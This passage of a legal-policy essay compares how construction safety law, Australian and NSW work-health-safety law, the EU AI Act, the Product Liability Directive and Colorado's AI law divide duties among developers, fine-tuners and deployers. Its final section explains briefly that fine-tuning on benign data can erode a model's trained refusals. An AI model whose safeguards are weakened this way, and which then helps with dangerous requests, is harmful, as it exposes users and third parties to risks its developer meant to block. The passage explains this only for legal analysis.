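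The companies had chosen the panels more than a year before the vacancy, so the vacancy did not cause that choice. A capable principal designer might still have questioned the wall, but only by reviewing work that everyone regarded as finished. The episode does show a weakness in the default rule, which ensured that somebody had the duties but gave them to the TMO after four better-qualified firms had refused them. The Regulations forbid a designer or contractor to accept a job it is not competent to do, but they have no such safeguard for a client that acquires the job by default.

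An AI rule that made the deployer responsible for anything nobody else had agreed to do would have the same defect. It would give a hospital that deployed a model, for example, more duties without helping it understand the model any better.

### The 2023 dutyholder rules

In October 2023 the government extended the system of named roles to the Building Regulations in England. Clients, designers, contractors, principal designers and principal contractors now have duties to see that building work complies with those regulations, including the rules on fire. The titles are the same as in the 2015 Regulations, and one firm can be principal designer under both. The 2023 duties also protect people who live in a building, whereas the 2015 duties mainly protect those who build, maintain or work in it.

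A designer must now take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building would comply with the Building Regulations if contractors followed the design. The principal designer must coordinate the design work to that end, and the principal contractor must do the same for the building work. Companies must also be competent to meet the regulations, as well as to work safely. Crawford's belief that an architect need only check a subcontractor's drawings for their general intent would be much harder to defend under these rules, whatever the contract said.

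Stricter procedures apply to higher-risk buildings, which include blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The Building Safety Regulator, a national body created after the fire, now approves work on these buildings in place of councils and private inspectors. Construction may not begin until the regulator has approved the plans, and the client needs its approval again before making a major change.

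At Grenfell, this power to prevent work from starting would probably have mattered more than the new job descriptions. Studio E and Rydon neglected their contractual duties to deliver a wall that complied with the law, and could have neglected statutory duties too. But Allen could no longer have argued that rejecting a poor application was pointless. A regulator able to stop the project could have insisted on knowing what the panels were made of, provided its staff read past the first page of the certificate.

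## Australian safety law and its extension to AI

At Grenfell Tower, each firm took the other firms' duties as a reason to check less itself. Australian safety law does not allow this. When several companies have the same duty, each must meet the full standard whatever the others do. This rule is in the model Work Health and Safety Act, completed in 2011 so that Australia's governments could each enact nearly the same law. Victoria is the only state that has not adopted the Act, according to the law firm Allens' *Recent developments in work health and safety law* (2025). In February 2026, New South Wales became the first state to add duties specifically about AI and other digital systems at work.

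### How companies share a duty

The model Act places its main duty on a "person conducting a business or undertaking", which covers companies, public bodies and the self-employed. Under section 19, a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health and safety of the workers it engages and of any others at work in the business whose activities it influences or directs. "Workers" includes contractors' staff. The business must also ensure that its work does not put other people at risk. A hospital therefore has duties to an agency nurse and to a patient, although it employs neither.

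Sections 14 to 16 set out what happens when several businesses are involved:

- No business can transfer its duty to another.
- One business can have several duties, and several businesses can have the same duty at the same time.
- Each must comply to the standard the Act requires, even if another has the same duty.
- Where they have duties over the same matter, each must carry out its own to the extent that it has "the capacity to influence and control the matter".

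These rules would probably give the electrical firm, the plastering firm and the general contractor different duties over the uncovered floor opening. The electrical firm could cover the hole. The plastering firm could keep its crew away and ask for a cover, and the general contractor could order one and check that it was in place. Control mainly determines how much each company must do, whereas the judges in the Sudbury case disagreed about whether control was a condition of the duty or only part of the defence. An Australian prosecutor also has to prove that the company failed to do something reasonably practicable, while in Sudbury the city had to prove its own diligence.

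According to Allens, South Australia expressly limits a business's duty to manage risks to what it can influence or control. The model Act used elsewhere includes that limit only in its rule on shared duties.

Section 16 also requires a company to do what it could have done "but for an agreement or arrangement" that purports to limit or remove its capacity. Section 272 voids any contract term that purports to exclude, limit or transfer a duty under the Act. So a general contractor cannot reduce its duty by agreeing that it has no right to stop a subcontractor's work. Under the US policy, such a clause is disregarded only if the company still directs the work in some other way. The Australian rule removes much of the incentive to give up control on paper.

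The rule would have a similar effect on some AI contracts. Suppose a model developer has a duty under the Act and agrees with a host that it will never see customers' prompts. The developer could not use that agreement to excuse its failure to notice dangerous misuse. The rule is less useful for open weights, because the developer has actually lost control, not just agreed by contract to give it up. A regulator would have to look at the decision to publish the weights, when the developer still had a choice.

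Australian law defines "reasonably practicable" at greater length than British law does. Section 18 requires a court to weigh how likely the harm is, how serious it could be, what the company knew or ought to have known about the risk and the ways of reducing it, and whether those ways were available and suitable. The court must consider cost last, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Because the section covers what a company "ought reasonably to know", a company cannot protect itself by never asking its supplier how an AI system was tested.

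### The duty to talk to one another

Under section 46, businesses with duties over the same matter must consult one another, cooperate and coordinate their activities, so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty applies in every industry and doesn't depend on anyone appointing a coordinator. At the Texas gas well, it would have required TCP, as well as the companies that handled the pipe, to find out what the others were about to do.

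The duty has less detail than the American standard for confined spaces, which specifies who must tell whom, about what, and when. A company can hold a meeting under section 46 and still leave without knowing who will test the pipe. The British principal contractor also has no exact equivalent in section 46, which makes nobody responsible for the consultation as a whole. (Australia's construction regulations do require a principal contractor on larger projects.)

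Safe Work Australia, the national body that maintains the model laws, applies this duty to new technology. It advises a business considering a digital system to consult any other business involved in the same activity or with a duty to the same workers. The business must also consult its own workers before introducing technology that may affect their safety. For a hospital, the most useful company to consult might be the one that trained the AI model, but section 46 obliges that company to reply only if it too has a duty over the matter.

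### Relying on expert contractors

The High Court of Australia accepted in *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012) that a company can sometimes leave safety to a specialist, even though every company must meet its own duty in full.

Baiada processed chickens in Victoria. It hired one firm to catch the birds at farms and load them, and another to drive them to its plant. In December 2005 a man died during loading while a forklift was moving crates of chickens. The state prosecuted Baiada for failing to provide a safe working environment, and a jury convicted it. Victoria's Occupational Health and Safety Act 2004 extended an employer's duty to contractors and their employees, but only for matters the employer controlled or would have controlled if not for an agreement. The prosecution argued that Baiada had control because its contracts allowed it to give the other firms instructions.

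The trial judge had not properly told the jury to consider whether hiring competent contractors might have been enough. The Victorian Court of Appeal accepted that this was a mistake, but a majority let the conviction stand because they thought the mistake had caused no substantial miscarriage of justice. The High Court unanimously disagreed and quashed the conviction.

The main judgment distinguished between what a company can do and what it is reasonably practicable for it to do. Baiada's legal right to give instructions proved only that it could have given them. The jury still had to decide whether the law required Baiada to instruct firms that appeared skilled and experienced, check that they followed its instructions, enforce those instructions, or do something else. The prosecution also had to do more than point to a step that might have made the work somewhat safer.

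The High Court held that a jury could find, on the evidence, that Baiada had done enough. It did not make that finding itself or hold that hiring an expert always satisfies the duty. *Baiada* was decided under Victoria's statute, not the model Act, but both use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", so the reasoning probably carries over.

The American examples suggest that such reliance is sensible when a company has good reason to trust the other firm, as the general contractor in OSHA's directive had with its electrical firm. TCP, by contrast, had clear reasons to doubt the other companies at the gas well.

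An AI supplier usually sees less of the workplace than Baiada's contractors did. The catching crew were doing the dangerous work and could see the forklift, the crates and the people nearby. A software company knows its product but does not usually see the ward where nurses use it. A hospital might reasonably rely on the company to test its product properly, but it would have a much weaker case for relying on the company to know how tired the hospital's night staff are, or whether anyone checks the letters before they go out.

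### Duties along the supply chain

Sections 22 to 25 of the model Act extend duties beyond people who share a site to businesses that design, manufacture, import or supply plant (the legal term for machinery and equipment), substances or structures for workplaces. Section 26 adds a duty for those who install plant or put it into service.

Each business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the plant poses no risks to the people who will use it at work or to others nearby. It must test or examine the plant as far as necessary, or make sure that someone has. Safe Work Australia explains that the designer must also tell the manufacturer what the plant is for, what tests and calculations showed, and under what conditions it is safe. The manufacturer, importer and supplier must each obtain this information and give it to the next business in the chain.

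Several of these rules would be useful for AI supply chains:

- A business that modifies plant may take on the duties of a designer and manufacturer. A fine-tuner would then be responsible for the version it had made, while the original developer kept its duties for the original.
- A business that manages plant must prevent unauthorised alterations. It must also make sure that people use the plant only for its designed purpose, unless a competent person confirms that another use adds no risk.
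- An importer has duties of its own, so there is a company in Australia for an inspector to approach when the designer is abroad. The British rule on foreign designs has a similar purpose.
- A designer must, on request, give current safety information to the people who use the plant, so far as is reasonably practicable. A hospital could therefore write directly to a developer several companies away, which would extend what it can see beyond the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described.

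An importer's duty could be hard to meet for AI. An Australian reseller of an American model may have had no part in training it and no way to examine it closely, and could not repair a fault in it. The duty would still have some effect, because the reseller could ask for test results, run its own tests and refuse to sell a product whose developer told it nothing.

These duties are broader than those of British designers under the construction regulations, which cover only building projects. They apply to forklifts, meat slicers and hospital beds, but it is less clear whether they apply to language models.

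### Is an AI model "plant"?

In July 2026, FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reported on new guidance from Safe Work Australia. The agency treats it as settled that designers of AI and digital technologies must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their products are designed without risks to health and safety. It says designers should decide on the product's intended use, functions and limitations, identify hazards, and assess and control the risks. They must also give the businesses that use their products adequate information about potential risks, including the hazards they have identified and how to control them.

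Much of this would improve AI supply chains if developers did it. But the guidance does not explain which provision of the Act creates the duty. Section 22 covers only designers of plant, substances and structures. A model is not a substance, which the Act defines as a solid, liquid, gas or vapour, and it is hard to call it a structure. So the duty in section 22 depends on whether AI is plant. Safe Work Australia is not a regulator, and its view does not bind a court.

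The Act defines plant as including "any machinery, equipment, appliance, container, implement and tool", any component of these, and anything fitted or connected to them. The word "including" leaves room for unlisted items. People commonly describe software as a tool, and courts tend to read safety laws generously because their purpose is to protect people. It would also be odd if a manufacturer had to design out a risk in a machine's gears but not the same risk in the program that controls them.

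On the other hand, everything on the list is a physical object. Safe Work Australia notes that the model Regulations exempt plant that relies only on manual power and is designed to be supported mainly by hand, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of machines and hand tools. Australian legislators have also named software when they wanted to include it, as in the national consumer law, which lists computer software in its definition of "goods". In *Gammasonics v Comrad* (2010), a New South Wales judge held that medical software delivered by download was not goods under an older sales statute without such wording. That case concerned a commercial dispute and a different word, so it is only weak evidence of how a judge might read "plant".

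The answer may depend on how the AI reaches the workplace.

| Form of the AI | Case for calling it plant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A program that steers a forklift or a robot | It is a component of a machine | Very little |
| Software installed on a workplace computer | It is a tool, or part of the equipment it runs on | The danger may come from its advice, not from the computer |
| A hosted model that staff use over the internet | It is a tool, and workplace equipment connects to it | Nobody delivers anything, so it is unclear who imports or supplies it |
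| Open weights | They are a component of whatever the downloader builds | The developer has published a file with no particular workplace in mind |

The first row is the easiest case because the physical machine is already plant. The last two rows cover most of the language models in an AI supply chain, and a prosecutor would take a considerable risk by relying on section 22 against their developers. Courts do not seem to have tested the question.

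The prosecutor might instead use section 19, which does not depend on whether the model is plant. As a business, a developer must make sure that its work does not put other people at risk. If it trains a model carelessly and the model injures someone in a hospital, the developer's work has arguably contributed to that risk. This argument is harder to make if the harm occurs years later, after other companies have changed the product. If the developer trained the model in California, an Australian state would also have to show that its law applied to that work, and then enforce a penalty abroad.

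The doubt weakens the other rules too. If a developer is not a duty holder, it does not have to consult the hospital under section 46, and it has no duty for the rule against contracting out to protect. The hospital would keep its full duty and would have to bargain for the information it needs. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding software to the definition of plant or by writing a separate duty for AI designers, but New South Wales did neither.

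### The New South Wales Act of 2026

The state's parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act on 12 February 2026, and it received assent six days later, according to the law firm Ashurst. The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". This definition is broad enough to include a language model, a delivery company's app and perhaps a spreadsheet formula that sets the weekend roster. The breadth does little harm here, because a harmless roster formula would require no precautions.

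The Act contains two main duties. The first, in section 19, adds to the list of things a business must do for its workers. The business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* calls this a clarification because the existing duty already covered such systems.

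The second duty, in the new section 21A, concerns systems that allocate work, such as a program that assigns patients to nurses or orders to warehouse staff. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that this allocation does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. It must also consider specific risks. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the version that the lower house sent to the upper house, lists four:

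- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

The LSJ, a journal for the state's lawyers, describes section 21A as Australia's first express safety duty aimed at digital work systems. The section requires a business to treat an algorithm that allocates work as part of its system of work, and to assess it for risks as it would a shift pattern or a production line.

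#### Who has the new duties, and who does not

Both duties fall on the business that uses the system. The law firm Holding Redlich advises that this business is responsible for the resulting risks even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work automatically. An employer therefore remains responsible for a roster that exhausts its staff when a supplier's software produced it.

This works well where the business also controls the algorithm, as when a delivery platform writes its own software and can change how many orders it sends each rider. It works less well for a hospital that buys a rostering product and can alter only a few settings. The hospital can still meet some of its duty by overriding the roster, hiring more staff or no longer using the product. But it may not be able to find out why the program keeps giving one nurse the hardest patients. Holding Redlich expects businesses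 to rely on their suppliers for help with compliance, but the two new sections do not oblige a supplier to give that help or to design the product differently. Model developers, fine-tuners and integrators have the new duties only for the systems they use on their own workers.

The new duties also protect only workers. If the hospital's letter-writing program leaves out a patient's drug allergy, the new duties do not apply, because the patient is not a worker and the error has nothing to do with allocating work. The Act adds nothing to the hospital's existing duty to other people, but that duty could still apply.

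The legislators made these choices to address the use of software to manage staff, and the Act is a sensible response to that problem. It is a weaker model for dividing duties along an AI supply chain because it puts every new duty on the last company in the chain.

Union officials with a safety entry permit can already inspect digital systems when they suspect a breach of the Act. A new power will let them require the business whose workplace they enter to give them reasonable assistance to access and inspect a relevant system. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The business could show them its settings, rosters and instructions to the system, but probably not the developer's training data or test results, which it is unlikely to have.

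#### Are the duties in force?

The main duties were not in force in mid-2026. Only the provisions that let SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, prepare guidelines on the union power, and some related provisions, began when the Act received assent. The rest will begin on a date the government has yet to announce.

The law firms disagreed about how long that wait had to be. Holding Redlich wrote that the duties in sections 19 and 21A needed only a proclamation to begin and did not have to wait for the guidelines. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* explains that most of the changes cannot begin until at least a month after the guidelines appear, a condition that resulted from opposition amendments. SafeWork NSW applies the same condition to all changes not yet in force, including the main duties. Its reading is more reliable because it administers the Act and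 has to write the guidelines.

SafeWork NSW planned two rounds of consultation with selected groups, followed by a public consultation of four to six weeks on a draft. The duties of every business that uses AI at work were therefore on hold until there was guidance on a separate matter, the access rights of union officials. The original section 19 reduces the effect of the delay, because it already requires a business to manage the risks of its digital systems. However, businesses are not yet expressly required to consider the risks listed in section 21A.

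National law may also change. Safe Work Australia began a review of the model laws in 2025, and its *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026) reports that the discussion paper drew 118 written responses. The review's report came out on 19 October 2026. According to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from the ACTU, the national union federation, the report calls for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies that would address surveillance, the allocation and intensity of work, and workers' loss of control over their jobs. These are much the same concerns as in New South Wales, and the statement mentions no new duty for the companies that build the systems. If the model laws come to cover substantially the same ground as the New South Wales Act, the state's minister must review whether the state's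 own provisions are still appropriate.

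## How the EU AI Act divides duties along the chain

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. New South Wales, by contrast, put its new duties on the business that uses the software, at the end of the chain. Under the AI Act, other companies can become providers later by rebranding the system, changing it or giving it a new purpose.

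The Act resembles the European rules for lifts and medical devices more than the law of building sites. The company whose name appears on the product must assess it before it goes on sale. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents* that lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act therefore distinguishes between a model, such as a large language model, and a system, such as a recruitment program built on it. A company may have duties for one or both.

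### Which duties apply now

The duties of model developers have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

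The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on the same day, but the EU postponed them in July 2026, when technical standards and national authorities were still not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official announcement, calls the two kinds "stand-alone" and "embedded" systems.

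If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Under the amending regulation, the first unit sold counts for all later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 and go on selling that version indefinitely without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes to an old design.

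### What counts as high risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for use in one of eight areas listed in the Act, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

A program that drafts a hospital's letters to patients is probably in neither group, unless it qualifies as a medical device that needs such an assessment. The Act lists systems for sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not systems for writing to them afterwards. Few of the duties below would therefore apply to the letter program, even though a letter that omits a drug allergy could kill someone. OSHA's policy has a similar gap, since inspectors can cite a creating or controlling employer only where a specific standard covers the hazard.

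### Providers and deployers of high-risk systems

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current text of the main articles, which divide the duties for a high-risk system roughly as follows.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check training data, write documentation and instructions, make human oversight possible, and have the system assessed and registered | Appoint competent people to oversee the system and give them authority and support |
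| During use | Monitor how the system performs, and keep the automatic logs under its control | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, check the input data it controls, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Correct the system, and withdraw it if necessary | Inform the provider and the authorities, and stop using the system if it may be dangerous |

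Several of these duties extend only as far as a company's control, much as they do in Australia. A deployer must make sure that input data is relevant and representative, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over it. If the host keeps the logs and the hospital cannot reach them, the hospital does not have to preserve them. Australia also requires a company to do what it could have done if no agreement had limited its control. The Act has no such rule, so a deployer could sign a contract that leaves it with few logs to keep.

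If a deployer has reason to think a system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. An exposing employer that cannot repair a hazard has a similar duty.

Public bodies, private companies that provide public services and some financial firms must also assess how certain high-risk systems will affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they may suffer and how the deployer will respond. It draws on information from the provider, and a deployer may rely on an assessment the provider has already done. This saves work, but the provider has probably never seen the place where the deployer will use the system, such as a particular hospital.

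The July 2026 amendments weakened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25 of the Act makes another company the provider of a high-risk system in three situations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's version of the amended text, lists them:

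- The company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the simplest case. If a software firm sells another company's recruitment program under its own logo, customers and inspectors will expect that firm to be responsible for it. However, the two companies may agree to divide the obligations differently. That can be sensible, because the company that built the program knows more about it, but an inspector may have to read a private contract to find out who is responsible. Australian law, by contrast, would void a contract term transferring a safety duty.

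A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A fine-tuner that retrains a recruitment program on a new employer's records could thereby make a substantial modification and become the program's provider. But if the original provider has already assessed the effect of customers adding their own records, a customer that does so stays a deployer.

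For general-purpose AI, the most important way a deployer can become a provider is by changing a system's purpose. Suppose a hospital instructs its letter-writing program to rank emergency patients by urgency. The hospital has given the system a high-risk purpose and so becomes its provider, even though nobody has retrained the model. It must manage the risks, produce the technical documentation and have the system assessed, probably without the staff or information it needs.

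The hospital would take on its role by choosing to use the program for triage, whereas the TMO at Grenfell became principal designer because nobody else would. The hospital could avoid the role by not using the program that way, so the rule may be most useful as a deterrent.

A manufacturer of certain regulated products can also become the provider of a high-risk AI safety component that it sells under its own name. An inspector investigating a faulty lift can then start with the company that made it.

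### What the original provider still owes

Once a new company becomes the provider, the original one stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", though it keeps its duties for the versions it supplies to others. The Act thus replaces one provider with another, whereas worksite law usually adds duty holders. For example, an electrical firm that cuts a hole in a floor keeps its duty when another contractor widens the hole.

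The original provider must still cooperate closely with the new one. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that, where relevant, this includes:

- enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess whether the system complies
- the system's known limitations and ways of failing
- targeted technical access, including for testing

A hospital or fine-tuner would need these things and could not easily produce them itself. The amendments also made breaching the duty punishable by a fine. The maximum fine for most breaches by companies in the chain is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

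But the original provider does not have to cooperate or hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. There is a fair argument for this exemption, since a company that sells a letter-writing program and says plainly that it is not for triage should not have to help a hospital that ignores the warning.

The exemption does not require the original provider to enforce the restriction. The provider could put one sentence in its terms, see from its traffic that hospitals are ranking patients, and keep selling to them. OSHA would ask what power the company actually had, whatever its contract said. The exemption also leaves the new provider worst informed when the original provider thought the use unsuitable. A better rule would require the original provider at least to pass on known dangers, which would take little effort.

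Even without the exemption, the duty to cooperate does not override trade secrets or confidential business information. The Act does not specify how to proceed if the only evidence of a failure is in test results that the original provider considers secret.

### Agreements with suppliers

A provider of a high-risk system often buys the model inside it from another company. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The requirement also covers suppliers of tools, services and other components, and the July amendments added AI models to the list by name.

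By requiring an agreement, the EU Act gives an integrator a legal basis for demanding what it needs, which the New South Wales Act does not. But the EU Act doesn't settle the agreement's terms, so the integrator will still have to bargain. A small software firm negotiating with a large model developer may be offered little beyond standard terms. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms. The US standard for confined spaces leaves much less to bargaining.

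The Act exempts suppliers from the written agreement requirement if they publish their tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. A programmer who shares code this way does not have to sign an agreement with every company that uses it in a recruitment system. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so a developer that releases one with open weights apparently needs a written agreement with any provider that builds a high-risk system on it.

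It is hard to see how that would work, because the developer may never learn who downloaded the model. Its licence could perhaps serve as the agreement, but a licence written for everybody can hardly specify the technical access that one recruitment firm needs. The legislators had a good reason to keep these developers within the rule, since a model affects a system's behaviour more than most components do. Requiring developers to publish test results and known faults, and to keep them up to date, might have achieved more than requiring an agreement.

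### What model developers must tell other companies

Developers of general-purpose models have duties even if nobody builds a high-risk system on their model. Article 53 requires them to:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities to request
- give information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
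- publish a summary of the content used for training

The second duty matters most for the supply chain. The developer must give integrators enough information to have a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act. At a minimum, this includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on the minimum list, although the developer must prepare them for the authorities. An integrator can argue that it needs them to understand the model's limitations.

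The developer owes this information to integrators, not to deployers. A hospital receives whatever the integrator includes in the instructions for the finished product. If Australian law treated the model as plant, the hospital could ask the developer for safety information directly. Under the European arrangement, each company passes information to the next and can leave something out. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, which take actions on their own over long periods, widen the gaps in knowledge between these companies. In their view, the Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a well-defined role. An agent that picks up new tools while it works fits none of these assumptions well.

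A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

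Article 55 also requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models and their computers against theft and attack. These are the Act's clearest preventive duties for the company at the start of the chain, and they do not depend on how any one customer uses the model. The July amendments left Articles 53 and 55 unchanged.

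The Act also divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises model developers and generally also supervises a system built by the same company or group that developed its model. National authorities supervise most other systems, as well as hospitals and other outside deployers, even when the AI Office supervises the provider. If a national authority suspects a company that only the AI Office can investigate, it may ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. At the gas well, by contrast, OSHA could investigate the companies on the site together.

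### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

A fine-tuner that sells its own high-risk system is an ordinary provider, however little training it did. A company that modifies a general-purpose model and passes on only the model is harder to classify. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission proposed an indicative threshold for this: the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

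The one-third figure is the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the July 2026 amendments did not add it to the text, so the Commission can change it without new legislation.

Take a model that required 10²⁵ operations to train. One third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Engineers usually estimate the operations needed for training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

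A token is a word or part of a word. For each parameter and token, the computer performs about two operations to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust it. If the model has 100 billion parameters, or 10¹¹, and a hospital software company tunes it on 10 million tokens, or 10⁷, the total is

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Ten million tokens is equivalent to perhaps 25,000 letters of 300 words each, but the company's training is still more than 500,000 times too small to reach the threshold. To cross it with this model, the company would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens, roughly a third of what the developer would have used.

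The guidelines also cover a fine-tuner that cannot find out how much computing power the developer used. Its threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For the largest models, this has the odd result that a fine-tuner is more likely to become a provider if it doesn't know the developer's figure. If a developer used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and disclosed this, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶. If the developer kept the figure secret, the threshold would be 50 times lower.

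A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, including any new training data. If the model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties in Article 55.

### Does computing power track risk?

Computing power has practical advantages as a test. A company can estimate it before training, and an inspector can check the estimate against records. Very large training runs are also more likely to give a model abilities that its original developer never tested. A high threshold spares thousands of small firms from paperwork for minor changes, such as teaching a model their house style.

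But the amount of training is a poor measure of how it changed the model. Training on the software company's 25,000 letters might improve the model's medical vocabulary or teach it to leave out drug allergies because the old letters did, and the number of operations would be the same either way. Researchers have also measured large losses of safety after very small fine-tuning runs.

Wang and colleagues object more broadly to rules based on computing power and model size. They argue that regulators of general-purpose models use these measures because they are easy to apply and because the models' many uses have little else in common. But the measures are often poor proxies for the harms that arise in particular uses. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and their effects, and limit technical proxies to cases where the benefits justify them. Their argument is persuasive for a letter-writing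 program, whose danger depends mainly on what the hospital does with the letters, but less so for a model that could help someone attack computer networks, because that danger is present across many of the model's uses.

Another weakness of the one-third test is that it measures a modification against the original model, so the more computing power the developer used, the more a fine-tuner can use before it becomes a provider. Yet changes to the most capable models are likely to matter most. If regulators applied the threshold to each company separately, four fine-tuners could also modify a model one after another, each using a quarter of the original computing power, and none would cross it.

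The British and Australian rules that can turn a company into a designer depend on what the company altered, however small the change, and have no comparable threshold. What was altered is more closely related to what could go wrong than the size of the change is.

The gap in the Act is narrower than the threshold alone implies, because a fine-tuner below it that supplies its model for a high-risk system must still make a written agreement with that system's provider. The gap is widest where the final use is not high-risk, as with the hospital letters, because the fine-tuner may then have no duty to test its changes or tell anyone about them. The Commission could lower the threshold without imposing a model developer's full workload on small firms, because the documentation duties already cover only the modification. A short record of what the fine-tuner changed and how it tested the result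 would be a modest burden.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people injured by a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

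The directive keeps more companies responsible than Article 25 does. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim against both the product's manufacturer and the component maker, provided the component was in the product with the manufacturer's consent or under its control. Each can be liable for the full amount, and the companies then divide it between themselves. A component maker can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. A model developer would presumably try to show that the integrator's system prompt caused the harm.

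Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also becomes a manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part they did not affect. A company that replaced a machine's motor could do this if the defect were in the door. A fine-tuner would struggle to do so because fine-tuning may have altered weights throughout the model.

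The directive also takes account of products that change after sale. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that a court must consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features when deciding whether the product was defective. A company that keeps control of its software through updates can remain liable for defects that appear later. A developer that hosts its own model is therefore exposed to more liability than one that no longer controls its model. This is reasonable in itself, but it gives developers another reason to give up control.

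### Reasonable care in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI took an approach closer to OSHA's. As originally passed, it required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by systems that influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The original text is useful here as an example of how to divide duties, but it shouldn't be read as a guide to the current law.

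Under that text, a developer had to give deployers documentation about the system's purpose, training data, testing and known limitations. If it discovered that the system had caused discrimination or was likely to, it had 90 days to warn the state's attorney general and the deployers it knew of. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact at least once a year, and let people appeal unfavourable decisions. A company that intentionally and substantially modified a system counted as a developer.

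Neither company could meet its duty just by saying the other was responsible, and a company that followed the listed steps was presumed to have taken reasonable care. The law also required that known deployers be warned directly, which Article 53 of the EU Act does not. But it covered only discrimination, so it would have applied to a model that rejected job applicants because of their age, but not to the missing drug allergy, which was left to other laws.

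## Fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards

A fine-tuner that Colorado's original law would have treated as a developer may make a model less safe without knowing it, because even training data that contains nothing harmful can weaken the model's safeguards. If the modified model then helps with a request that the original model would have refused, it is hard to say which company caused the hazard and so resembles OSHA's creating employer.

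Some of a model's safeguards are filters that a host runs on requests and answers. Others are in the weights, because developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights, and if the new examples never call for a refusal, nothing in the training preserves the tendency to refuse.

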